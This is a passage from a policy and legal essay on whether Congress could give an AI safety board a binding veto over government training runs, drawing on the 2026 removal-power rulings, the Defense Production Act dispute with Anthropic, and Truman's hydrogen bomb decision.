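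Chief Justice John Roberts began with the clause that vests "the executive Power" in a single president. Presidents cannot carry out the laws alone, so other officials use that power on the president's behalf. If the president cannot dismiss those officials, Roberts argued, voters cannot hold the president responsible for what they do. He found the same view in the First Congress, whose 1789 laws creating the first departments assumed the president could already dismiss their heads. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for penalties, and Roberts classed all of this as executive work.

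Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the only removal procedure in the Constitution's text is impeachment. On her reading, the House in 1789 debated whether the Senate had to approve dismissals but never decided whether Congress could limit the reasons for them. More than a dozen presidents had since accepted such limits. She also warned that a president could defeat party-balance rules by dismissing everyone from the other party, or even reduce a commission to a single member (the FTC had two commissioners left when she wrote).

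Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but was uneasy about the result. Congress had given these agencies enormous powers, possibly on the assumption that presidents would not control them, and a president can veto any bill to take those powers back. A Congress that designs an AI safety board after 2026 will at least know, when it decides what powers to grant, that the president can dismiss the board's members.

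### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected one institution, the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook, five days after a housing official publicly accused her of having committed mortgage fraud before taking office. A judge ordered that she stay in her post while she sued, and in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) five justices refused to suspend that order. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both cases.

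Roberts justified the exception on historical grounds. The directors of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, answered only to private stockholders. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. Roberts wrote that the founders had feared that even a suspicion of political control would ruin the currency, and that the Federal Reserve continues their tradition.

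The ruling also gave the protection some force. A president must tell a governor what the evidence is, offer a way to reply and set a deadline, although this can all be done briefly and in writing. Trump's social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet these requirements. The cause must suggest real unfitness for the job, and courts may check whether the president just wants someone more congenial. Courts may also keep a governor in office during the lawsuit, whereas Slaughter was out of office for most of her case.

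Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought the history was wrong. He wrote that the early banks had no sovereign power and that the Federal Reserve's designers had copied Europe's central banks, above all Germany's. He would have allowed Cook's dismissal. Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected that the Court was settling novel questions on an undeveloped record. Amy Coney Barrett thought the constitutional question lay outside the case, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), she saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Because the exception passed by only one vote, it is a weak basis for a second one.

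Under a footnote in *Cook*, if the example board's members have no for-cause protection, their six-year terms limit how long they can serve but do not guarantee them any minimum time in office.

### Is certifying a training run executive power?

The board's lawyers would start with Roberts's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". If government staff train a model on government computers, the board's refusals restrict the government itself, and the board fines nobody and regulates no company. The majority also declined to define the outer limits of executive power, and acknowledged that Congress can create offices without executive power.

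I doubt

 that this would persuade the justices who decided *Slaughter*. Roberts described one thing that is enough to make an agency executive, and did not call it the only one. The postmaster in *Myers* regulated nobody either. He ran part of a government operation, and even Slaughter accepted that a president must be able to dismiss officials like him. Roberts also relied on *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which described interpreting a law to implement it as the "very essence" of executing it. The official in that case calculated spending cuts that the president then had to make, so his decisions, like the board's, bound the government. And if contractors do the training, a refusal does fall on private parties.

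The military purpose makes the board's case harder. Sotomayor accepted that courts could step in if Congress stopped a president from carrying out constitutional functions "in areas like war or foreign affairs". A president who persuaded judges that the run was such a function might have won under her approach too.

The Congressional Research Service expects the Court to look for founding-era parallels when other agencies ask for an exception. The closest parallel to a safety board is probably the Mint's board, an outside check on the quality of something the government made. Under a 1792 law, the chief justice and several senior officials met each year to watch an assay of the Mint's coins, and mint officers whose coins fell too far below the standard lost their jobs. Sotomayor cited the board as evidence of early independence. Roberts replied that the president could have removed the chief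 justice from the board, though not from the bench, and that cabinet secretaries held most of its seats. The history of weapons production favours the president, since the early republic made its muskets at armouries under the War Department. Congress also could not simply give a safety board's job to the Federal Reserve, because *Cook* does not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

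Congress could protect members of a body from removal if the body only investigates and reports. The majority said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and *Slaughter* leaves room for offices whose powers are purely informative. Such a body could inspect the project but could not hold the certificate. Congress might forbid a run until 30 days after the body had reported. This would be much like the automatic pause after a bid protest to the Government Accountability Office, whose head a president can't dismiss. But the pause would end even if the body reported that the run was unsafe.

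Another possibility is to give the certificate to a lower-ranking engineer. The Court has allowed for-cause protection for some "inferior officers", who work under a superior, and it did not say in *Slaughter* whether that protection survives. But in 2021 it held that patent judges could be inferior officers only if a superior could review their decisions. A protected engineer's refusal would probably have to be reviewable by a superior whom the president could dismiss.

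### What Congress can still require

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several tools that Congress still has. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can require a supermajority or set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part before an agency acts. The Service warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act. That inability is useful for a certification gate, because the run stays illegal until the board acts.

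If the statute required approval by four-fifths of the members in office, a president could dismiss four opponents and the one remaining supporter could meet the threshold alone. The law should instead require four affirmative votes, however many seats are empty. If no more than three members may belong to one party, at least one of those votes must come from outside the president's party. This protection is limited, because a president can nominate a sympathetic independent and may argue that the party limit itself interferes with the power to choose nominees. The Court has not ruled on that argument.

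Judges enforce quorums. The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, once spent 27 months with two members and decided almost 600 cases. Before it lost its other members, it had delegated its powers to a smaller group to avoid a quorum problem. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the two members had no authority to decide those cases because the law required three. To prevent a similar workaround, a safety statute should forbid the safety board to delegate certification to a committee, its chair or its staff.

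Congress should also state that the ban on uncertified runs stays in force if a court strikes down the members' protection from removal. In earlier cases the Court removed the invalid clause and left the rest of the law in place, and a footnote in *Slaughter* defends that practice. Without an explicit instruction, though, the president's lawyers could still argue that Congress would never have wanted the ban without independent members to certify runs, so the ban must go too.

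### Dismissal under a stop order and under a gate

If the example board's only power were to order a run stopped, three of its five members would have to vote for the order. If three members saw alarming test results and called a meeting for that afternoon, the president could dismiss all three at noon. The two remaining members could not produce three votes, so the run would continue, and nobody would have broken the law. If the three had voted before being dismissed, their order would remain in force unless the statute let the remaining two cancel it. A president with good information about the board would therefore dismiss the members before they could vote.

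Under a certification gate that requires four votes, the sequence is different:

1. The board considers the run, and two members vote for it and three against. The run may not start.
2. The president dismisses the three opponents. The two supporters still lack two votes, so the run remains illegal.
3. The president nominates replacements. At least two must win Senate confirmation and then vote yes.
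4. The board votes again, four in favour, and issues the certificate.

How many members the president must replace depends on the first vote. If three members supported the run and two opposed it, the president needs to replace only one. If all five opposed it, the president needs to replace four. Requiring all five votes would make refusal easier, but the president would still not have to replace more people than had voted no.

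Dismissing a member can leave an agency unable to act. In January 2025 Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox from the labour board, which left it with two members, one short of a quorum, and it could not decide cases for most of the year. The delay suited employers who were happy to wait, but a president who wants a training run certified would want a prompt decision.

### The nuclear regulators after June 2025

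The NRC is the closest real institution to the example board because its commissioners can refuse to license a reactor. Trump had faulted it for approving too few commercial reactors, and in May 2025 he signed an order to reform it. About three weeks later he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the agency was created in 1975, and his term ran to 2029, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

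The email dismissing Hanson gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Three Democratic senators replied that the law allowed dismissal only for cause (*Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson*). *Humphrey's Executor* was still in force, but Hanson did not sue, and a for-cause rule does not protect a board whose members accept unlawful dismissal.

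The commission shrank but never lost its quorum of three. Its chair, David Wright, had to leave when his term ended on 30 June, and returned after the Senate reconfirmed him. Commissioner Annie Caputo resigned on 1 August. Ho Nieh joined on 4 December, for a term ending in 2029, and Doug Weaver joined on 22 December (Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026)). All five commissioners testified to a House subcommittee the following April (Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* (2026)).

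Supporters of nuclear power had worried about delay. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, told Utility Dive that a full commission was nearly twice as efficient as one with three members. He explained in E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership* that with only three members, a single commissioner can block a quorum. A president who dismisses members of a licensing body can therefore slow the approvals he wants.

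The slowdown in this case was temporary, with less than six months between Hanson's dismissal and Nieh's arrival. The episode gives a rough idea of how long a gate might hold against a president whose party controls the Senate, though it does not show that the new commissioners lowered any safety standard. A six-month delay could matter a good deal in an AI race. Future delays could be shorter, because in autumn 2025 the Senate changed its rules to let a majority confirm many lower-ranking nominees in one vote.

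### Replacements, temporary appointments and open defiance

A president will look for nominees who already favour the run. Senators can question them at a hearing, but a friendly majority may regard support for the run as a qualification. The threat of dismissal can also be enough to influence a board without anyone being dismissed. Roberts recognised in *Cook* that a governor who feared removal on a pretext would have that in mind when voting. Members of a safety board who can lose their jobs the same day would have more reason to worry, and a certificate they signed under pressure would not show it.

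A president could install acting officials on the board faster than confirmed ones. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets a president fill many vacant posts temporarily, usually for up to 210 days, without a Senate vote. The Act excludes members of boards that govern an independent agency or a government corporation, but that exclusion might not cover a safety board inside the Department of Energy. Congress separately excluded the commissioners of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which sits within the department, and this suggests it saw that the general exclusion might not cover them. The safety statute should bar anyone from serving on the board in an acting capacity.

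An acting safety board could certify a run in its first hour, before a court could rule on whether its members were lawfully appointed. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board of the Inter-American Foundation, a small aid agency, and named an official, Pete Marocco, as an acting member. He then dismissed the foundation's president. A district judge ruled in April that Trump had no power to appoint an acting board member, but by then the administration had cancelled almost all of the foundation's grants.

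The Constitution also lets a president fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess, and Congress cannot remove that power by statute. Barack Obama used it in 2012 to appoint three members of the labour board during a three-day break. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) the Court ruled the appointments invalid and said a break of less than ten days is normally too short. The Senate can therefore prevent recess appointments by meeting for a few minutes every three days. A Senate that wanted to help the president could take a longer break, and anyone appointed during it could serve until the end of the Senate's next session.

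A president who wanted to act faster might claim the power to issue the certificate personally. *Slaughter* offers some support, since Roberts wrote that officials like the commissioners exercise the president's power and not their own. But the ruling concerns dismissal and does not hold that a president may cast the votes that a statute assigns to a board. *Myers* left open whether a president can overrule an officer to whom Congress has specifically given a decision.

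If the president orders the run without a certificate, the dispute returns to the question Truman lost in the steel case. Dismissing the board first would still help the president in court, because lawfully removed members could no longer sue over their nullified votes.

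## The Defense Production Act threat against Anthropic in 2026

Truman's lawyers could not name a statute that authorised the steel seizure. A president who wanted to override a safety board would look harder for one, and would most likely choose the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the executive give orders to private companies in the name of national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, because Anthropic would not drop two limits on military use of them. Those limits were a private company's contract terms, which are much weaker than a veto created by Congress, but the dispute is still the nearest thing so far to a test of whether the executive can force an AI developer to give up a safety restriction.

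### What the act lets a president order

The compulsory powers are in Title I of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950). The president may require a company to perform defence contracts before its other work, and may require any company capable of performing such a contract to accept it. In practice, an agency usually marks an order as "rated" and the supplier fills it ahead of other orders. The president may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks national defence requires. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the government used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government has otherwise rarely used this power, so its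 limits are largely untested.

Congress has broadened the act's definition of "national defence", which now covers energy production, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Joe Biden used the act to support clean energy and Donald Trump used it for natural gas. In October 2026 Trump invoked it again to raise oil production, after determining that energy shortfalls put national defence at risk (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Grabow (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Defense Production Act*, calls the law a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. Several of these programmes offered companies money under another part of the act rather than commanding them, but the same definition governs both parts. A president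 could easily treat a race to build AGI as a defence problem too.

The act does limit the president's powers. The president cannot impose wage or price controls unless both houses of Congress pass a joint resolution, and cannot ration petrol among consumers without Congress's approval. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough of it without serious disruption. Advanced AI chips would probably qualify. The act once also allowed the government to requisition property, through the procedure that Truman's government had called too cumbersome. Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes, so a president can now use the act to give orders to the owner of a data centre but not to take the building.

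Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for an AI company, but its executives might worry about prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that still refused would be in contempt of court.

Section 707 shields a company from damages and penalties for anything that results from complying with an order, even if a court later declares the order invalid. The rule makes sense for a factory that delays a civilian customer's delivery to make shells. But it might also protect a contractor that carried out an uncertified training run under a DPA order. If so, Congress would have gained little by making contractors liable for such runs.

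The power to impose contracts excludes contracts of employment, so the president can order a company to train a model but cannot use that power to make a particular engineer take or keep a job. If the few people who understood the training system resigned, the company might be unable to comply. Government lawyers might answer that the exclusion appears only in the clause on contracts, and that the president may still allocate "services". A judge would then have to read that one word as allowing the government to conscript workers.

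### An expiry date of 11 December

Most of the act's provisions are temporary, and Congress has often renewed them late. They lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived them until 30 January 2026 and then extended them to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then extended them to 11 December 2026. The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 in August, the House passed it 370 to 48 on 1 September, and the president signed it into law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

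The act is therefore still in force in early December 2026, but it expires in a few days unless Congress extends it again. Temporary funding for federal agencies runs out on the same date. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported on 23 November that Congress had not yet settled the 2027 spending bills. That makes another short extension of the act more likely than a careful rewrite.

A lapse of the Act would give a safety board little protection. The law firm Haynes Boone advised clients that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but can arguably place new rated orders under contracts they have already awarded. On that reading, a president who signed a broad contract for computing power before a lapse could keep drawing on it during the lapse. The liability shield in section 707 never expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production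 Act* (2025).

A House committee approved the DPA Modernization Act by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The act would extend the DPA to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) says this could narrow the president's discretion. It would do little to narrow it for AI, because the president declares national emergencies and Congress can rarely end one. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would add the reform to the annual defence bill. It includes a one-year limit on controlling a material's civilian distribution, extendable by 180 days, but a training run would finish long before that limit was reached.

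### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Anthropic had sold Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department, in an AI strategy memorandum, to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. That language would allow the military to use a supplier's AI for anything the law permitted, even if the supplier objected.

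Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave the company until Friday to agree. He said that if it refused, the government could use the DPA to compel it to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein writes that by then other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted those terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

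Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk instead of issuing a DPA order. Congress created that label to keep sensitive systems free of suppliers vulnerable to sabotage by a foreign adversary. The Pentagon formalized the designation in early March. Before the deadline, Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats contradict each other. A DPA order presumes that the country needs Anthropic's technology badly enough to compel its supply, while the designation presumes that the technology is too dangerous to buy.

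Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, finding that officials had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies during the litigation.

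The Washington court's reasoning should worry anyone designing a safety board, because the government could make the same argument against a temporary court order during an AI race. If judges accepted it, the run would continue until final judgment. An automatic suspension written into the safety statute would apply without requiring a court to weigh the harms.

Anthropic kept its two limits but lost a customer, and Hegseth could still get the capability from other companies willing to sell it. One developer's refusal therefore does little to restrain the government while others will do the work, and the availability of other suppliers may have mattered more than the legal strength of the DPA threat. Rozenshtein had warned that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change a company's behaviour. Anthropic did not give way, but a smaller company with one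 large government contract might have.

### Dropping a contract limit and retraining a model

Nobody has tested in court whether the DPA could have compelled Anthropic to comply. Rozenshtein's answer depends on whether the government demanded that Anthropic supply the existing Claude without the contract limits or retrain Claude to remove the safeguards that training had built into it.

Both raise the question of whether the act covers products a company does not already make. Rozenshtein draws on James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, who reports that the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency believe it does. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to grant such a power clearly. The Commerce Department's regulation partly supports him, because it ordinarily lets companies reject rated orders for things they do not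 supply. The major questions doctrine, which three justices used against Trump's tariffs, would also count against the government, although Congress plainly meant the act to authorise some compulsion.

Government lawyers would describe Claude without contract limits as the same product, because the terms of sale would change but the model's abilities and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would not. They would also rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks fit. Anthropic could reply that its usage limits are part of the service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulation gives the company some support, since it lets suppliers reject buyers who will not meet their regular terms. Section 707 also helps, because it forbids suppliers to impose different terms on rated orders than on comparable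 orders. This suggests that Congress expected the supplier's usual terms to apply.

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government because the allocation clause is so broad. The regulation is a weak defence for Anthropic because both of its exceptions apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", and the commerce secretary works for the president.

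The government would have a weaker claim to a retrained model. Retraining takes engineers, computing power and many decisions about how the new version should behave, and the result looks much more like a new product. The government could argue from the act's text, which defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. But a court might refuse, as a New York magistrate judge did in 2016 when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone. The judge would not give the government a power that Congress had chosen not to confer. The FBI was relying on a general statute about court orders, however, and the DPA would give the government a stronger legal basis. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts regard a company's choices about its model's values as expression, a question the Supreme Court has not settled.

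A DPA order is most likely to succeed when it changes only the terms on which a company supplies something it already has. This is a problem for a safety board because many AI safeguards are such terms, including usage policies, access limits and monitoring requirements. Safeguards built into a model's weights are harder to remove by order, although engineers who obtained the weights could remove them without the company's help.

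### Orders to stop

A few months later the executive used a different law against Anthropic. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

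Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. A president can use them quickly because the main statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agency actions. A company can still challenge those decisions on constitutional grounds, but it cannot make the usual argument that the agency acted unreasonably.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, vowed in an interview that autumn to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

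The government can therefore halt a leading model within days, without a safety board or a new act of Congress, which is useful in a real emergency. But the official who imposes the halt works for the president and can lift it at the president's request, so the power gives no protection against a president who wants to go faster. If a company declined to lend its engineers or model to a run that the board had rejected, the Commerce Department could even threaten to take the company's commercial products off the market. The employment exclusion and the limits on the DPA would then matter less, because the president could bargain instead of issuing an order that a court could review.

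### A second project beyond the board's reach

If the president responded to the example board's refusal with a DPA order, the order could require a contractor to give the run priority, but the government project would still need its certificate for the run to be legal. Title I grants power over private suppliers but has no clause setting aside other statutes. Congress would also have passed the ban on uncertified runs later and in more specific terms, and courts are reluctant to conclude that a general law implicitly overrides a specific one.

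A more careful president would leave the board alone and build elsewhere. If Congress had written the ban to cover only runs "in the national AGI project", the Pentagon could start a second project under another name and supply it through the DPA:

1. The Pentagon places rated orders with cloud companies for several months of computing power. This is the easiest step to defend in court, because the companies already rent out computers and the government is only moving to the front of the queue. Customers who lose their places cannot recover damages from the cloud companies.
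2. It obtains a strong existing model to build on. An AI company that sells only access to its model could argue that handing over the weights would be a new product. A willing company would raise no objection, and a model that the government already owned would need no DPA order at all.
3. Military staff and contractors continue the training at a site where the board has no inspectors.

The plan doesn't require a private company to create a new model against its will, so it avoids the weakest part of the government's case against Anthropic. It could also stay out of public view for some time. The DPA generally forbids officials to publish information gathered under it if the president considers it confidential, and officials might cite this rule to keep the board from learning how much computing power the government had ordered.

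People would be the hardest resource for a second project to obtain. Engineers who know how to train the largest models are scarce, the DPA gives no clear power to conscript them, and those working on the official project would notice colleagues leaving. If the government had merged the leading laboratories into one organisation, a second project would have to take its staff and chips from the first. If the government had instead contracted several competing companies, one of them might already have everything the president needed.

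The project would also need money, because the government has to pay for what it orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included about $30.4 billion for DPA programmes, which is roughly three times the example project's budget. But the Pentagon requested that money mainly to strengthen supplies of chemicals, minerals, munitions and similar goods, and could not simply spend it on a training run. September's stopgap law also temporarily bars agencies from using its funds to begin a project that had no appropriation in 2026, though officials might argue that they were only expanding an existing AI programme.

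This route is more dangerous than a direct DPA order against the board. The board stays in office and keeps its budget and certificates, while the most important run takes place elsewhere. Its members would have no refusal to enforce, and the public might still believe that the safety veto worked.

### The clause that would close it

Congress should apply the ban to any training run above the threshold that a federal agency conducts, funds, directs or supplies with computing power, whoever owns the computers and whatever the programme is called. It should count further training of an existing model together with the earlier training, so that nobody can stay below the threshold by starting from an almost finished model. The national project should need the board's approval before its weights leave its control, a requirement that would extend Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoint on access to new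 systems.

Congress should also amend the DPA itself, and section 104 already contains two possible models. The first bars the government from using Title I to make anyone help produce chemical or biological weapons, unless the president or a designated cabinet-level official authorises it. A similar clause for AI would not stop a president who wanted the run, because the president could waive it. The second, on wage and price controls, is a much better model because only Congress can lift it. Section 104 is also among the provisions that do not expire.

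A clause on that model could read: "No provision of this Act shall be used to require, supply or excuse a covered training run that lacks a certificate, unless Congress has authorised that run by joint resolution." The word "excuse" is meant to remove the liability shield. Without that word, a contractor could carry out the run, lose in court and still owe nothing. The board's permission to sue should expressly cover DPA orders, because the DPA puts the attorney general in charge of all litigation under it.

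To make the clause easier to enforce, any agency that places a rated order for computing power above a set amount should have to send the board a copy within a few days, despite the act's confidentiality rule. Cloud companies could have the same duty. The board would then know where to ask questions, though a large order does not prove that anyone is training a model, since the same chips can run finished models for millions of users. Congress could conveniently add these amendments to the DPA Modernization Act or whatever bill next extends the law.

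A ban on federal projects would still not cover a model that a private company trained on its own initiative and with its own money, then sold to the government without a DPA order. Congress could forbid agencies to acquire any model above the threshold without a certificate, but the board would then have to license nearly every advanced model that the government uses. It would need far more staff, and a slow review could leave hospitals and cyber-defence teams with outdated tools. The constitutional argument would also be weaker if the ban covered a finished model that commanders wanted during a war. A narrower rule would require a certificate only if the government had requested the training run or promised in advance to buy the model. Officials could evade that rule with an unwritten promise, which the board would struggle to prove.

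## Truman's hydrogen bomb decision, 1949-1950

The president in the example orders an uncertified run because a rival is gaining ground. Harry Truman faced much the same choice two years before he seized the steel mills. On 31 January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, three months after the government's atomic scientists had advised against an all-out effort. Nobody in the American atomic programme held a safety veto, so Truman did not have to defeat one. The usual lesson drawn from his decision, that safety advice loses in a race, therefore concerns advice rather than vetoes.

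### Who controlled the weapons programme

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) transferred atomic weapons from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president could remove its five members only for cause, as with members of the Federal Trade Commission.

The Commission could research weapons on its own authority, but to manufacture them it needed the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The president held this certification gate, and the commissioners had no equivalent check on the president. If they declined to develop a weapon, the armed forces' liaison committee could object to their "failure to act". A service secretary who agreed could take the objection to the president, whose decision was final. The president could also direct the Commission to let the armed forces make a weapon themselves. Either route allowed a president to override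 a reluctant Commission lawfully, without an emergency and without dismissing any commissioners.

The scientists had less power than the commissioners. The Act created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, whom the president appointed for six-year terms, to advise the Commission on scientific and technical matters. The Act did not require anyone to follow, answer or publish the committee's advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. Its members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, and Harvard's president, James Conant.

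### The Soviet test and the October report

On 3 September 1949 the US Air Force learned that a weather plane had picked up radioactivity over the North Pacific. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb five days earlier, and Truman told the public on 23 September.

The Commission was in poor shape when the news arrived. *Atomic Shield*, its official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how Senator Bourke Hickenlooper had spent the summer accusing the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement". The evidence included a missing bottle of uranium, most of which staff later recovered, and a fellowship for a communist student. Most members of the congressional committee cleared the Commission, but the hearings left Lilienthal exhausted and his colleagues cautious.

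Time's *THE ATOM* recounts that on 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, proposed an all-out effort to build a far larger bomb and urged the Commission to consult its advisers. Ordinary atomic bombs split heavy atoms. The "Super" would use such a bomb to ignite the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, so the size of the explosion depended only on how much of it an aircraft or ship could carry.

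Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. None of them would endorse a high-priority programme, and the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported their unanimous view that it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. The ninth adviser, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written to Oppenheimer that he could not bring himself to conclude that the country should hold back.

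They split six to two on how firmly to renounce the weapon. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted an unconditional commitment and wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced." Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to call the programme ethically wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge against it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

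The advisers objected only to the hydrogen bomb. In the same report, they asked for more fissionable material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use. They also backed the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to increase its efficiency.

Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant had not always objected to the Super. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and supported work on it again by 1947. Conant also endorsed the Commission's efforts until the Soviet test. Their opponents could therefore ask why the three had accepted slow work on the weapon but found a fast program intolerable.

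### Three votes to two

The commissioners normally consulted the Pentagon and then decided for themselves whether to develop a new type of weapon, but this time they passed the question to Truman. Lilienthal (1949) sent him a memorandum, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that included the sentence "We recognize fully that this decision is one for the President."

Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb with the Pentagon's agreement. Smyth, a physicist, pointed out that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, and he asked for an early review.

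The three opponents gave up the one formal decision in which they had a majority when they sent the memorandum on 9 November. They had good reasons: Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was preparing to act, a public argument seemed certain, and a Commission that had just survived a summer of hearings could not settle the matter alone.

Supporters of the bomb were better organised. The physicist Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since 1942, campaigned for it with Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez, Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee and had sponsored the 1946 Act. In a long letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, McMahon went through the advisers' arguments one by one and told Truman that if the Soviet Union got the Super first, catastrophe was "all but certain". He put the cost of developing it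 at $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of what the Manhattan Project had cost.

On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised the secretary of defence that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. As a first step, they asked for a programme to find out whether the bomb could work. Two days later Strauss (1949), in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, asked for its development to be given the highest priority. He argued that a "government of atheists" would not give up the bomb on moral grounds.

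### Seven minutes at the White House

On 19 November Truman had referred the question to three men: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. Johnson favoured the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson had the deciding voice. The three met as a group only twice, on 22 December and 31 January, because the first meeting turned into a quarrel between Johnson and Lilienthal. In January Johnson sent Truman another paper from the Joint Chiefs without going through the group, and Truman told an aide that the paper made sense. Lilienthal had already announced he was leaving the government.

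On January 31 the three agreed on a recommendation, which Lilienthal signed despite his objections. They took it to Truman shortly after noon, and the meeting lasted about seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his reservations, but Truman cut him short. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said the United States had no choice.

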